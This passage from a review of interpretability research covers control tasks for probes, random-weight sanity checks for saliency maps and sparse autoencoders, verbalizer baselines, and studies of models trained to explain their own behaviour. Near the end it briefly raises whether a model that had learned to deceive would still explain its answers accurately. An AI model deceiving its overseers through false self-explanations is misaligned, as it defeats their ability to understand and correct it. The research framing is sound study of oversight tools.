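Selectivity can also rank probes wrongly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a prompt scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe, although other results in the paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn them equally well from any model's activity, including an untrained model's. *Information-Theoretic Probing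 with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for how hard the property is to extract.

Control tasks remain a standard baseline in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, and researchers now adapt them to test for particular shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for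 a Qwen model, so they must have learned something besides position.

### Untrained models

Researchers can also keep the tool fixed and randomize the model's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for feature attribution, where the tool usually needs no training. A model's weights store what it has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change when the weights do. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), which changes with the weights. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and compared the attributions before and after. In a related test, they trained the model on shuffled labels.

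*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

Failing the test isn't conclusive, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps for an untrained model looked different. When an image has only one prominent object, the maps for trained and untrained models may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

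Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activity x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is a direction and zⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most directions at any one time. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept. To check this, they have a language model read passages that activate a feature, describe the feature, and then use the description to predict where else the feature is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score.

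Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The trained and random versions had similar scores in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest ones. The score fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

An untrained network with random weights responds to the same word in the same way each time. One feature of such a network responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". Features like these are easy to describe, and the descriptions can be true. A high score therefore shows that a feature has a simple description, but not that it reflects anything the model learned.

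Trained and random models did differ in how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average score can fail to reflect what autoencoders find in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. They scored 100 features per autoencoder and used several seeds only for the smallest model, so they could also have missed modest differences in the scores.

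### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the part of the network that determines which inputs activate each feature stayed random. In a third, the directions could move, but only a limited distance from their starting values. The researchers summarise their main results for Gemma-2-2B as follows:

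| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If guessing would score 0.5 on the two middle measures, the placebo share is over 90% for interpretability and 86% for detecting concepts.

These placebos still learn a good deal. When the directions are fixed, the network can learn when to use each one. In the third version, the directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction at that limit can also have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The 0.79 for variance explained seems to come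 from this third version, which allows plenty of real learning.

Some tests distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used a few features to control how a model identifies the recipient in a sentence about giving. Fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a random encoder as wide as the trained one as its placebo. On biomedical matching tasks, trained features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the placebo on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers decided in advance to keep the paper's title only if trained features did significantly better in at least 12 of the 16 cases in their main comparison. The placebo had a slight handicap, because 11% of its features were never active in its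 calibration sample.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth type recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally common, so autoencoders can work under favourable conditions.

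Known directions can also be used to test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true directions. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last.

### Describers without access to the model

It is similarly unclear whether verbalizers, the language models that describe another model's activity in words, describe that model or only its input. In the general-knowledge test described at the start, a Llama model that read only the text matched a trained verbalizer. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activity, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's average accuracy over the six types of question was 0.64, the same as the verbalizer's. A verbalizer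 could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target model on facts about them, such as their country and favourite food. In one version the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, in another they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third they invented the facts as well. The table averages accuracy over six kinds of fact.

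| Facts known only to the target | Text only | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled among people | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer did fairly well only when the answers could be guessed from the name. When it received activations from the target model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

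The zeros could mean that the verbalizer cannot report unfamiliar facts, or that the activity it received did not contain them in a readable form. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the facts, but not that the facts were present in the layers they examined. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple probe trained on the target's activity averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to find there. A test like this needs a positive control, such as a probe that reliably reads the same facts.

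The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer and gave it activity from a target model that had never seen them. An accurate description of the target would have contained none of the facts, but the verbalizer's answers matched them 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models knew the facts. Some of these matches are lucky guesses, but whether the target knew the facts made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on questions that the two models would answer differently.

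### Another model as the explainer

A model that explains itself starts with the same knowledge as the model it explains. The natural control is to train a different model on the same explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using the results of standard interpretability procedures as the correct explanations.

In one task, the explainer reads a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and predicts how the target's answer would change without the hint. In another task, the explainer predicts the effect of activation patching, which replaces part of the target's activity with activity from a different input. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct.

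| Target and task | Trained on itself | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama, removing a hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen, patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama, patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Both models had this advantage, so it can't be due only to one model being better at learning explanations.

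When the gain is measured from the untrained score, the other model reproduces 66% to 87% of it. These shares are probably too high, because some of the gain came from learning general facts about the task. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6% of the hint questions, but it changed on about two-thirds of them. An explainer trained on explanations from other questions would be a better baseline, because it would learn how often answers change but not which ones do.

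Qwen's advantage over Llama in the patching task came largely from the text. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen without the inserted activity, it scored 59.9%, compared with 64.0% with the activity and 54.1% for Llama. More than half of Qwen's lead therefore remained. Its accuracy apparently came from information about how it tends to answer such questions, and the activity added only about 4 points.

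For descriptions of features, the advantage seems to depend on how similar the explaining model is to the model being explained. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features, while its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0 on the same features and Qwen scored 70.3. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training set scored only 58.5, so the trained models had learned more than stock phrases.

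A larger Llama model with 70 billion weights scored only 63.9. When the researchers trained a mapping between the two models' activity before starting explanation training, the larger model's score rose to 74.1. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from differences in how the two models represent information. A model can be good at explaining features without special access to itself if it represents information in a similar way.

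### Explanations of a model that keeps changing

Training a model to explain its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, but the training explanations describe the model as it was before training. A model that has learned only to imitate them will keep describing its old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* tests whether this happens.

The researchers first recorded how Qwen3-8B answered each input with and without a particular cue. They turned the results into explanations such as "the response would change to B", and fine-tuned the model on them with the loss

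L = −log p(e | q) + λ KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term trains the model to give the recorded explanation e when asked question q. The second is a behavioural regularizer, with strength λ, that penalises differences between the original model's answer probabilities, p₀, and the current ones, p.

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat during training, so the researchers tested the trained model again with and without each cue and made a second answer key from its current behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. According to the explanation used in training, removing the hint changes the answer to B, but an accurate explanation of the current model would be that the answer stays the same. On the hint task, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour in 88% of cases and the original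 model's behaviour in 78.5%.

The two keys differ only where behaviour has changed, and those cases separate imitation from self-description most clearly.

| Task | Cue | Disagreements resolved in favour of current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Moral judgements of Reddit posts | First- or third-person framing | 82% |
| Refusing or answering requests | The user's stated role | 63% |

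The training labels were wrong in all of these cases, so the model can't have learned the right answers by copying the labels. The researchers call the result introspective coupling. They also found it on the hint task in four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

Without the regularizer, the result reversed, and explanations fitted the model's original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The model's behaviour had also drifted much further from the original. During training on the hint task, the current and original models agreed about 54% of the time, compared with 86% with the regularizer.

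### Easier labels and shared circuits

External explainers did no better on the trained model than on the original, as described earlier, so training had not simply made its behaviour easier to describe. The model also scored above 88% on the F1 measure both for cases where the answer changed and for cases where it did not, so it was not exploiting an imbalance between the two by always predicting "no change".

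The researchers then used activation patching to look for a shared mechanism. They chose pairs of questions where the same hint affected the answer differently, and copied the model's activity from one question to the other at many combinations of layer and word. For each combination, they measured how far the model's answer and its explanation each shifted. They calculated these shifts the same way as the tracing effect, but from the model's raw scores instead of probabilities.

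Across positions, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.89 in the regularized model, 0.527 in the model trained without the regularizer, and about 0.20 in the original model. The same internal activity therefore seems to produce both the answer and the explanation in the regularized model. The model may simply compute its answer as usual when it processes the question and then report it.

The evidence is less consistent for the answer the model gives without the hint. Patching from questions where the answer changes to questions where it doesn't shifted that answer and the explanation together, but patching in the reverse direction did not. The researchers cannot yet explain this asymmetry. These measurements were also noisier because the words at the patched positions differed between the paired questions.

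### When coupling appears

The researchers hypothesize that explanations stay coupled to the model's current behaviour only if the training explanations are close to that behaviour. They tested this by rewriting the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's behaviour at that step. The model's explanations tracked its current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither current nor original behaviour well. The model drifted about equally far from the original at every share tested, so the labels' agreement with current behaviour mattered more than the model's closeness to its starting point.

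The 70% threshold may apply only to that experiment, which used a learning rate (training step size) five times the usual one because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. In another experiment, at the usual rate, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour instead of its own. The two sets of explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. The explanations Qwen then produced still matched its own current behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

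A test of different learning rates is direct evidence against the hypothesis. Higher rates made the model drift further from the behaviour described in its labels, which should have weakened the coupling. Instead, the advantage for current behaviour grew, even though explanations became less accurate overall. There was no advantage at the lowest rate. Trainable capacity also mattered. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, coupling appeared at the larger set sizes but not the smaller ones, although behaviour drifted in every case. They conclude that several factors are probably involved.

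### A training effect that produces insight

The strongest evidence that the model learned to report on itself comes from nonsense questions, such as which label an imaginary crystal should receive. Training taught the model particular answers to these questions but included explanations only for ordinary ones. For 90.5% of the nonsense questions, the model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint. On new nonsense questions, for which it had received neither answers nor explanations, it was right 79.8% of the time.

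Knowledge of the world cannot explain these results, because the questions have no true answers. On the new questions, the model almost always followed the hint when there was one, and its answers without a hint were spread nearly evenly over the four options. Predicting those answers required information about the model's own arbitrary choices. A model trained on the same kind of explanations, but not on nonsense questions, predicted its answers only at chance level.

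The explanations are still narrow. Each describes, in a fixed format, how an answer would change if one cue were missing, and the researchers trained a separate model for each task. They don't yet know whether the models could learn to give other kinds of explanation, or whether a model that had learned to deceive would still explain its answers accurately.

Even so, the result makes it harder to divide a gain into training effects, task information and insight. With a few examples in the prompt but no explanation training, Qwen gave the right explanation in only 14% to 18% of cases, so its later accuracy is an effect of training. That accuracy also reflects insight, because the explanations follow the model's behaviour where it departs from the training labels. Training created a link between explanation and behaviour that the original model largely lacked, so using a control to show that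 training caused the improvement does not rule out insight. The researchers had to detect insight by scoring the same explanations against both the model's current behaviour and the behaviour it was trained to describe.
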